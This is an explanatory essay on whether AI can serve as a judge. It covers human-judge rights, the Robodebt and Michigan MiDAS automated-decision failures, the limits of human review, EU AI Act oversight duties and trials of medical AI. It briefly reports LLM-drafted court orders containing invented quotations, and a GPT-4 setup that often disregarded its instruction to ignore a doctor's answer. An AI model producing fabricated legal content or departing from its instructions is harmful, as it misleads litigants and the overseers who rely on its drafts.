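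Many of the judges in *No judicial drones* would hand over small claims or routine work to AI, so Smith's description of them as almost uniformly sceptical is too simple. The study is useful for learning judges' reasons, but a sample of 12 is too small to show how common each view is, and nearly all of them sat in the higher courts. Only one came from the county court, where small claims are heard. Judges also have an interest in whether AI takes over their work. One worried that if AI made the job less fun, talented lawyers would no longer take the pay cut that becoming a High Court judge usually involves.

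### What the law guarantees

No major human rights treaty explicitly grants a right to a human judge. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights applies when a court determines someone's "civil rights and obligations" or a criminal charge, so it covers both the rent claim and Colin's trial. The hearing must be fair, public and reasonably prompt, and the tribunal that holds it must be independent, impartial and "established by law".

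Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, similarly guarantees equality before the courts and a fair and public hearing by a competent, independent and impartial tribunal. It also gives criminal defendants the right to a lawyer of their choice and to a free interpreter if they need one. The UN committee that oversees the treaty regards the right to such a tribunal as absolute, so a state can't use its backlog of cases to justify an exception.

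Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, is the only one of these provisions that mentions automation. It gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has wide exceptions. It doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. A parliament could therefore use the last exception to set up an automated small-claims court. The word "solely" also limits the right to fully automated decisions. The GDPR doesn't cover criminal investigations and prosecutions, for which the EU has separate rules.

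The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now generally take significant decisions by software alone, which Article 22 generally prohibited. They must tell people about the decision, let them put their side and contest it, and have a human step in afterwards if asked. Stricter limits remain for decisions using sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. A decision counts as automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", which should stop organisations from avoiding the rules by having someone sign decisions without reading them.

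Governments have promised more in non-binding documents. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United States and others as having endorsed such a right in guidelines on AI ethics. These guidelines mainly describe review by a person who has the final say. Shany (2023) calls the right "putative" and examines how lawmakers have justified new human rights in the past, namely through moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. The list of governments suggests that the political support exists, at least on paper, but the arguments about Colin show that the moral claim is still unsettled.

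### Does a tribunal have to be human?

If "tribunal" can only mean human beings, Articles 6 and 14 already contain a right to a human decision-maker, although their texts don't mention one. In his May 2025 speech, Vos concluded that an AI is probably not an independent and impartial tribunal, though he could see both sides. By October, in *What a difference a year makes* (2025), he was calling this one of the most critical legal questions of the day. He reported that some people think a machine's decision could satisfy Article 6, "but many more think not".

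He argued in May that a machine can only mimic independence, because its training determines its answers. He immediately conceded that upbringing and education shape humans too, but said the crucial difference is that machines can't feel empathy or show mercy. That may be a good reason to want human judges, but it has little to do with independence or impartiality. A judge is independent if nobody can pressure her and impartial if she favours neither side. Impartiality might even be easier to achieve with a machine, because it has no feelings.

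One argument for a human decision-maker rests on the meaning of "tribunal". In a 2020 case about Iceland, the European Court of Human Rights held that a tribunal must consist of judges chosen on merit, which includes both technical competence and moral integrity. The case was not about software, but it is hard to say what moral integrity would mean for a model.

The other argument is about who controls the machine. *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025) describes a Polish system that allocates cases to judges. In one draw it gave 56 cases to one judge and few or none to others. Because the authorities hadn't published its source code, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether this was chance, error or manipulation. A Warsaw court has referred questions about the system to the EU's Court of Justice. If people can't check whether software that only allocates cases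 is independent, they will have more trouble checking software that decides them. This argument would be much weaker, however, against a machine whose workings and updates outsiders could inspect.

Vos also fears that if a machine can't be a tribunal, courts may breach Article 6 whenever machine learning informs a decision. That seems unlikely while a judge actually makes the decision. The European Court of Human Rights has long allowed bodies that aren't tribunals to deal first with many civil matters and minor offences, as long as the person can then take the case to a court with full power to review the facts and the law. A state might defend automated first decisions in small cases on that basis. Defending Colin's prison sentence that way would be much harder, because the Court expects a proper tribunal from the start in serious criminal trials.

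Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, takes the firmest position. She argues that a state can't provide an independent and impartial tribunal without giving people access to a human judge, and that a defendant's lawyer must be human too. The Polish article *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("The right to be judged by a human") likewise argues that Articles 6 and 14 already imply a human judge, and that they should say so explicitly.

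A special rapporteur's reports don't bind states, and Satterthwaite asserts her reading of the treaty more than she derives it. The judges she consulted agreed that AI must never make final decisions. Some cited the sensitivity of family cases, and others thought only a human verdict respects a criminal defendant's dignity. Still others argued that AI can't reason, which is a risky basis for a right because it would weaken as the models improve.

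Satterthwaite does not oppose all automation. She notes that Brazil has more than 80 million cases waiting, and that many people there think faster adjudication is worth the risks of AI tools. She accepts that some uses may justify their risks after proper consultation. But she makes no exception for small claims, where several of the British judges would have started, because the people who bring them may depend heavily on the outcome. A landlord with twenty flats can easily absorb a loss of 2,400 euros, but that is more than a month's pay for a tenant who earns 1,500. Satterthwaite would say that the size of the claim is no reason to deny the tenant a human judge.

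## Errors made quickly and in large numbers, and whether human review catches them

If a judge wrongly enforces the clause on written notice, one tenant pays 960 euros too much. If a court's software makes the same mistake, every tenant with a similar clause may pay too much, and the mistake can spread a long way before a higher court corrects it:

wrong decisions = decisions per day × share of cases affected × days until correction

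Suppose the clause decides 5 percent of cases and the first successful appeal takes six months. By then, a judge who finishes 400 cases a year will have got ten wrong, while a program that decides 1,000 cases every working day will have got about 6,250 wrong. Automation greatly increases the rate of decisions but does little to shorten the time until a successful appeal, because a losing tenant still has to notice the mistake, find a lawyer and wait for the appeal court.

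### A hundred judges and one program

Suppose 100 judges each decide 1,000 cases that depend on the same clause, and each judge has a 10 percent chance of having misunderstood the law. On average, ten judges will get it wrong, producing 10,000 wrong decisions out of 100,000. A single program with the same 10 percent chance that decides all 100,000 cases also produces 10,000 wrong decisions on average, but it will get either none or all of them wrong.

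How far the result can stray from the average depends on whether the judges' errors are related. If p is each judge's chance of error, n the number of judges and r the correlation between their errors, then

variance of the share of wrong decisions = p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the judges err independently, the correlation between their errors (r) is 0 and the standard deviation is 3 percentage points, so the share of wrong decisions will nearly always be between 4 and 16 percent. If r is 1, they all err together and the standard deviation is 30 points, the same as for the single program. Real judges are somewhere in between, since they read the same textbooks, and many in the car-accident experiment seem to have applied the same outdated rule. Even when r is 0.2, the standard deviation is about 14 points. A court with 100 judges may therefore offer much less protection against a shared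 mistake than one would expect from its size.

Buying several LLMs from different companies may not protect a court much against errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. These were not court cases, but the result suggests that courts should not treat agreement between models as proof that they are right.

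### Robodebt

The best-documented case of fast error is the scheme known as Robodebt, which Australia's Department of Human Services ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department took a person's annual earnings from tax records, divided them evenly among the 26 fortnights of the year, and compared this average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to explain, and it demanded money back if it received no satisfactory explanation.

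Suppose a student earns 26,000 Australian dollars in six months of work, then spends six months on benefits with no earnings, and reports all of this correctly. Averaged over the year, his income is 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so he appears to have hidden 1,000 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100 (an invented rate), he seems to owe 450 dollars a fortnight, or 5,850 dollars, when he owes nothing. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge thought it should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials that many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work, for which such an average is usually wrong.

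Officials had previously used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, an advocacy group's selection from the official inquiry. They had also examined the file and used their legal powers to ask employers for information. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, and could also face an automatic 10 percent penalty. In an ordinary court, whoever claims a debt has to prove it. The department wanted to reduce its staff's involvement and preferably remove it. A whistleblower alleged that staff were not allowed to check a result against evidence the recipient or their employer had already supplied.

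According to Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 of them. Some of them may have been overpaid, but averaged income alone gave the government no legal basis for demanding the money back. Beach, the Federal Court judge who approved the latest settlement, also mentions many documented deaths connected to the demands.

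When people appealed, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases, but the government kept using it. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, concluded that the scheme was consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the original proposal for cabinet. It cleared the other four people it investigated. The scheme ended soon after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful.

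A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the Robodebt scheme was flawed from the start, broke social security law and often produced wrong results. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) quotes the commissioner, who was dismayed that the Ombudsman, the tribunal and other watchdogs had not presented "any hindrance to the Scheme's continuance".

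### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency automated accusations of fraud. Its program, MiDAS, operated without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015, according to Government Technology, and handled cases from as far back as 2007. In a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, claimants alleged that MiDAS sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer used, and recorded fraud if they didn't reply within ten days. The agency could then demand the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes a woman who lost her job at a cleaning company, claimed benefits she was eligible for, and later got a letter demanding over $13,000.

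*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes people who lost their homes, cars and part of their wages. When lawyers began to challenge the accusations, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for them. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people.

The agency eventually reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

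| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The commonly quoted error rate of 93 percent comes from an earlier batch, in which the agency found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Some people still owed money after a reversal. In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. In others, the agency had made much the same mistake as Robodebt. An employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later discovered that the person hadn't earned them in the weeks they claimed benefits.

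The investigators may have caught most of the errors, even though 44 percent of their findings were wrong. Suppose that 85 of every 100 cases they received were wrong, the same rate as among the computer's own findings, and that they passed on all 15 correct ones. For 44 percent of their findings to be wrong, they must also have passed on about 12 of the wrong cases and stopped the other 73. The agency probably sent investigators a different sort of case, so this is only an illustration. Still, it shows that if a program is wrong often enough, a large share of what gets past even fairly good reviewers will be wrong too.

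### From simple formulas to language models

Robodebt and MiDAS were simple software. Robodebt's central step was a division, and a clerk with a calculator could have made the same mistake more slowly. Because neither system used anything like an LLM, these cases are not evidence about how well an LLM reads a lease.

An agency could still use an LLM the way officials used this software. The officials made people disprove its results, treated silence as an admission, and took money before anyone independent had looked at the case.

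An LLM's errors would probably be less regular than Robodebt's. An LLM that read the student's whole file might notice that his job had ended in December, which the averaging formula ignored. But it might also give too little weight to a landlord's promise on the phone whenever the tenant describes it in clumsy German. That error could affect 3 percent of cases, and no inspector would find a faulty line of code behind it. An LLM can also make an error as uniform as Robodebt's if a ministry adds one wrong sentence to the model's standing instructions, such as "Only written notice counts."

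### Finding and undoing a uniform error

A uniform error is easier to find than a scattered one, because a single test can expose it. Anyone who tried Robodebt's formula on one casual worker would have seen the problem. A uniform error is also easier to correct, since one change to the software protects everybody from then on, and the records can identify the people already affected. By the time the government settled the first class action, it had refunded 707.9 million of the 751 million dollars it had collected, according to the Federal Court of Australia. If 433 officials had each made different mistakes in 1,000 cases, somebody would have had to reopen every file to find the errors.

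Compensation for the other harm is taking far longer. The 2021 settlement added 112 million dollars, and in June 2026 the court approved another 475 million, after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began. In Michigan, people whose fraud findings were reversed did not get back houses that the bank had already sold.

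An error can also be easy to find yet persist for years if the people who find it can't change the software. Each person who won at the Australian tribunal escaped their own debt, but the formula stayed in use for everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) proposed several ways for individual wins to affect the whole system. It said departments should make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts and tell senior officials about important tribunal decisions. It also said the tribunal's successor should publish significant social security decisions, and a public body should have the power to audit automated decisions.

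Courts would find mass correction harder than the Australian government did. A government can cancel debts that people owe to it, but a court that discovers 6,250 wrong rent judgments has to take money back from the landlords. Many of them will have spent it, and they have a reasonable claim to rely on a judgment that was final. This is a strong argument for catching the error before the court issues the judgments.

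### Fifty-eight seconds each

The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, who must approve or can change the machine's output before it takes effect. The protection this gives depends first on how much time that person has. If an LLM produces 1,000 drafts a day and two reviewers work eight hours each, they have about 58 seconds per draft. At a normal reading speed of 250 words a minute, a reviewer can read about 240 words of the draft in that time, without opening the case file.

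To give each draft ten minutes, the court would need

1,000 drafts × 10 minutes / 480 minutes per working day ≈ 21 reviewers

Even an hour's review of each draft would take only 125 people, compared with the 375 judges needed to decide the same cases at three hours each. A court that hires two reviewers has chosen to keep almost the entire saving from automation, so it can't blame the technology for errors they miss.

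In his Sydney lecture, Vos warned that if a judge receives 1,000 decisions from a machine, economic and time pressures "will inevitably lead to judicial approval" of what it recommends. He considers the line between machine-made and machine-assisted decisions the hardest problem in this area, partly because AI will be able to help judges much faster than they can check its work.

Even with more time, reviewers would miss some errors. If 5 percent of 1,000 daily drafts are wrong and reviewers catch 60 percent of those, 20 wrong judgments still go out every day. Errors also become harder to spot as the model improves, because a reviewer who sees one wrong draft in 200 stops expecting any. Reviewers who no longer write judgments may lose the skill they need to check them, as some doctors seem to have lost skill at tasks they left to AI.

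### Do people actually check?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt bad algorithms while front-line staff take the blame for errors. He proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all, then produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would be able to review both before the system starts.

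In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some of them had a computer aid that usually alerted them when they needed to act. When the aid gave no alert, they missed about 41 percent of the events, while students without an aid missed about 3 percent of the same events. Having the aid apparently made students less likely to check the instruments themselves.

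Judges who use risk scores often overrule them, as in the randomised bail trial, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign of over-reliance in the research as a whole. Stevenson and Doleac found that a sentencing tool's influence in Virginia shrank over time, the opposite of what we would expect if judges were becoming dependent on it. In a laboratory study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

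None of this refutes Green, though. A reviewer can fail by approving a bad recommendation or by rejecting a good one, and most bail judges who overruled a tool did worse than the tool. In an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted better than people without it, but significantly worse than the algorithm alone. Judges in Virginia were also more likely to depart from the tool in favour of longer sentences when the offender was black. Reviewers who often override a tool are willing to disagree with it, but they may not be able to tell when it is wrong, as a court needs them to.

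### Is a fluent draft different from a score?

The bail studies are about scores, and an LLM's draft judgment may affect a judge quite differently. A judge who sees a score of four out of six still has to decide what to do with the defendant, whereas a draft judgment already contains a decision and reasons, and she has only to sign it. Disagreeing with a score also takes very little effort, but if she disagrees with a draft, she may have to spend two hours writing a new one while the other drafts pile up.

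Some older evidence also suggests that judges defer to recommendations from people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konečni in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. An LLM's draft is more like a prosecutor's argument than a number, because it gives the judge reasons she can adopt.

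Writing with an LLM can also change what people think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Participants given a writing assistant that the researchers had steered towards one side argued for that side more often, and their answers to a later survey moved the same way. They weren't judges and had no duty to be impartial, so the effect in court may be smaller. An experiment that gave judges LLM drafts with planted errors and counted how many of those drafts they signed would settle more than further bail studies, but as far as I know, none has been published.

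Two incidents from July 2025 show how an unchecked draft prepared with AI can be issued as a court ruling. In New Jersey, the federal judge Julien Neals withdrew a decision in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out that it contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of cases. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate replaced an order that had blocked a state law on diversity programmes in schools. The original order named parties who weren't in the case and misquoted the law. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley published in October 2025, Neals said that an intern had used ChatGPT, against the rules of his chambers, and Wingate said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both judges said that the drafts had been issued before the usual checks.

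If that account is right, nobody had properly reviewed the drafts, so these weren't cases of automation bias. They do show that a fluent draft can look so finished that people skip a review everybody believed was in place. The lawyers in both cases found the errors within weeks, because they knew the documents and had a reason to read every line. Our tenant has no lawyer and might well assume that a case cited in her judgment exists.

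### Article 14 and the courts

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They are also expected to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A court that uses such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

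The high-risk list includes AI that helps judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. Purely administrative work, such as blacking out names or passing messages between staff, is not on the list. Narrow procedural and preparatory tasks are also exempt if they don't materially influence the decision. A tool that summarises the tenant's correspondence might seem to qualify for this exemption, but leaving out the thermometer photograph could materially influence the decision. Plain if-then programs don't count as AI under the Act, so these duties might not apply to a European system like Robodebt.

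The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses like these, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

As Vos points out, Article 14 doesn't ban machines from advising judges. It also sets no minimum time per case and doesn't require a court to measure how many errors its overseers catch. Two trained reviewers with 58 seconds per draft could have every power the article lists but no time to use them. Asking them to be aware of automation bias may not help much, if Dominguez Braswell is right that judges need more than a general knowledge of their biases to correct them.

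### Designing a review that works

A court could have the reviewer decide before she sees the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and similar designs. They asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. People accepted less of the bad advice if they had to choose first, wait, or ask for it than if it appeared immediately with an explanation. They also liked these designs less, which is a problem for any court that lets its staff choose the software. Deciding first also takes time. If a judge needs half an hour to read the main documents and note which way she leans, 1,000 cases a day would need 63 judges working eight hours each.

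A court could also plant drafts with known mistakes among those sent for review, and remove them before they reach anyone else. This would keep reviewers alert and show how much they miss. Security software at many airports similarly inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage, partly because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. This evidence comes from visual searches, though, and a weapon in a suitcase is easier to define than a weak legal argument. Reviewers might also learn to spot the planted mistakes while still missing real ones.

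For uniform errors, sampling is probably the best method. Suppose the court picks 20 of the 1,000 cases at random each day and has judges decide them from the file without seeing the draft. At three hours per case, this takes seven or eight judges. If an error affects a share e of all cases, the chance that at least one of n sampled cases contains it is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

The mistake about written notice affects 5 percent of cases. The chance that human review catches it is 64 percent on the first day and more than 99 percent after five days. By then the software will have got about 250 cases wrong instead of 6,250. If the court also holds every judgment for a fortnight, it may be able to correct all the wrong ones before any tenant has to pay.

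The judges who decide the sampled cases have to know the law on this point themselves, and a single disagreement with the software may be their own mistake. Sampling is slow to find rare errors. An error that affects one case in a thousand would take about 150 working days to have a 95 percent chance of appearing in the sample. Sampling also doesn't help a tenant whose case was outside the sample and went wrong for a reason specific to that case. She still depends on the reviewer with ten minutes, or on an appeal.

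A court can also start with a few dozen cases a day and expand only if the sample looks good. Robodebt also had a pilot, but the department went ahead even though the results, according to excerpts that Self Employed Australia reproduces, implied that 60 percent of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

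## Medicine as a comparison

Doctors also make decisions that can lead to someone's death, and researchers have tested AI far more thoroughly in medicine than in the courts. Medicine can therefore help to separate objections to machine judges that are about serious decisions in general, and apply equally to software that reads X-rays, from those that don't apply in medicine and so probably depend on something particular to law.

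### Faster alerts and false alarms

In many severe strokes, a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, and brain tissue keeps dying until a doctor removes the clot. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a randomised trial at four stroke centres in which software checked scans for these blockages and alerted the medical team by group message. Among 243 treated patients, clot removal began about 11 minutes earlier with the software. The researchers hadn't designed the trial to show whether patients recovered better. But delay does so much harm in these strokes that the test described earlier for trading accuracy against speed would allow quite a few false alarms, especially as a doctor can dismiss one by looking at the scan.

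The Epic Sepsis Model illustrates the problem of too many false alarms. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs fast treatment, and hundreds of American hospitals installed the model before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88 percent of its alerts were false. At these rates, in 1,000 stays it would flag about 22 patients with sepsis, miss 44 others, and raise about 159 false alarms. Its AUC was 0.63, slightly lower than those of the pretrial tools in Desmarais's review.

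The doctors who used the model couldn't easily have noticed this, because they met its alerts one patient at a time. A judge who corrects a draft now and then would have the same difficulty working out how often the software is wrong. The remedy in both fields is for somebody to count the errors across many cases.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram (breast X-ray) in Sweden's screening programme. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 9 or less, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

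With AI, the radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and did 44 percent fewer readings. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. A more useful measure is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear mammogram and the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

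The researchers had decided in advance that the rate of interval cancers with AI could be at most 20 percent higher than with double reading. It was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the AI passed. AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) describes this as a reduction in interval cancers, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. Screening detected 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without, and correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

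This is among the best evidence for using AI in a serious decision. Most of the time saved came from dropping second readings of mammograms that the software rated low-risk. A radiologist still looked at every image and could check a highlighted spot quickly. Sánchez hypothesises that AI may help more with tasks like highlighting spots because its output is easy to check, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. If he is right, courts should expect more from software that points the judge to a photograph in the file than from software that writes her judgment.

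Medicine also has machine-made decisions. In a trial with 900 diabetic patients, software looked for eye damage without a specialist checking its results. It detected 87.2 percent of the patients who had the disease and cleared 90.7 percent of those who didn't. But a patient with a positive result normally sees a specialist next, so the software's decision is closer to ordering a hearing than to giving judgment.

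### Doctors with and without a language model

The results are less consistent when the AI is an LLM and the task is diagnosis. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez summarises, GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent on difficult written cases. Doctors with access to it scored 76 percent, only slightly more than the 74 percent scored by doctors without it.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to keep more of that advantage by changing how doctors and the AI worked together. They set up a version of GPT-4 to make its own diagnosis, compare it with the doctor's and point out where they disagreed. Among the 70 American doctors who took part, those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85 percent. Those who answered first scored 75 percent on their own and 82 percent after seeing the AI's answer and revising. The paper gives the score for the AI alone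 as 87 percent in one place and 90 percent in another, but the difference from the assisted doctors wasn't statistically significant.

When the doctor answered first, the AI saw that answer too. It was told to ignore the answer until it had analysed the case but, judging by the transcripts, it often failed to. A court that wants a second opinion from an LLM should therefore not show it what the judge thinks.

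Even with help from stronger models, doctors have still done worse than leading models alone. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), which has since been extended, gave 101 American doctors written cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Each doctor handled some cases with GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, and some without AI. They did better with it, but not as well as leading models alone. On average, they exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it per case, and they left out many of its good suggestions. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' or GPT-5.4's. So the doctors knew some things the model had missed, like bail judges who see something useful in the courtroom, but they were bad at combining their own knowledge with the model's advice.

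People working with a model can sometimes outperform the model alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students using ChatGPT-4o got 77.5 percent of diagnoses right, compared with 32.4 percent for students without it. The students using it also did better than ChatGPT alone, but the trial used only three written cases.

The LLMs saved little or no time. In a trial described in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 improved doctors' answers to questions about treatment by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes to each case. Swedish radiologists saved time because the AI removed a reading, but a doctor who consults an LLM has to read its answer as well as the case.

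### Ten thousand patients in Kenya

All these LLM trials used written cases, so they couldn't measure whether anyone got healthier. In 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested GPT-4o on real patients at 16 Kenyan clinics for *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The clinicians were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and are not doctors. GPT-4o read the notes of about half of them as they typed and warned them of possible mistakes. According to Michigan Public (2026), one clinician says the tool helped her catch a child's condition that she would otherwise have missed and that may require surgery.

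Among 9,691 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of those whose clinician had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but this difference could be due to chance. The tool may have helped a little, but the trial didn't show that it improved patients' health.

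Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the notes were clearly more likely to approve the diagnosis and the treatment plan when the clinician had used the tool. An earlier study of the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16 percent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 percent fewer in treatment. These results alone would suggest that the tool was a success.

Volokh's proposed competition, in which experts rate opinions by humans and machines, is comparable to the review of the notes. Courts have no equivalent of the check on patients two weeks later, because later events will not show whether a better-rated judgment was also more just.

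The clinicians also often ignored good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92 percent at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice completely in only a fifth of these cases, and the experts considered 72 percent of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. Most American bail judges who overruled a tool also did badly, so this weakness of human review doesn't come from legal training.

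### Wrong advice with a good citation

Researchers have tested how doctors respond to errors planted in AI advice, which nobody seems to have done with judges. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Some got ordinary LLM advice, and the others got advice with serious errors in three of six cases. The doctors who got the faulty advice reasoned less accurately. Since all the doctors had been trained, the trial can't show whether training helped, but it didn't fully protect them from the errors.

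Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. In another experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The least experienced were right 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The fake AI was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a real product would be, so the experiment probably exaggerates the danger in practice. Doctors in a further study did about equally badly whether they thought the wrong advice came from an AI or from a human expert, so judges who sign drafts written by their clerks may face a similar risk.

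Citations can make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer written questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing an LLM's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The LLM helped them correct 110 wrong answers but led them to abandon 23 right ones.

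The cases in which the doctor was right at first and the LLM was wrong are particularly relevant to a court. When no source seemed to support the LLM, doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the wrong answers with apparent support may have been more plausible even without it. Still, a real precedent that doesn't quite fit the case could mislead a judge more than the invented quotations in Judge Neals's withdrawn decision, which a lawyer could expose by looking them up.

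Omissions are even harder to notice. More than 80 percent of the potentially severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in AI advice were omissions, such as leaving out a necessary test. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez cites, ten radiologists working alone detected 71 percent of the cancers that the AI had missed. With the AI's help, they detected only 39 percent. A judge who reads a summary that omits the thermometer photograph faces much the same difficulty.

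### Losing the skill to work alone

People who rely on AI every day may get worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues on colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to mark possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during the examination. It counted only colonoscopies done without the software. In the three months before the centres introduced it, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 percent. In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent.

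Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on the software, according to Fortune (2025). But the researchers compared two periods instead of assigning doctors or patients at random. The patients examined without AI in the later period may have differed from those in the earlier one, although the effect remained after adjusting for factors including age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The study also can't show whether the loss lasts. The confidence interval for the loss runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

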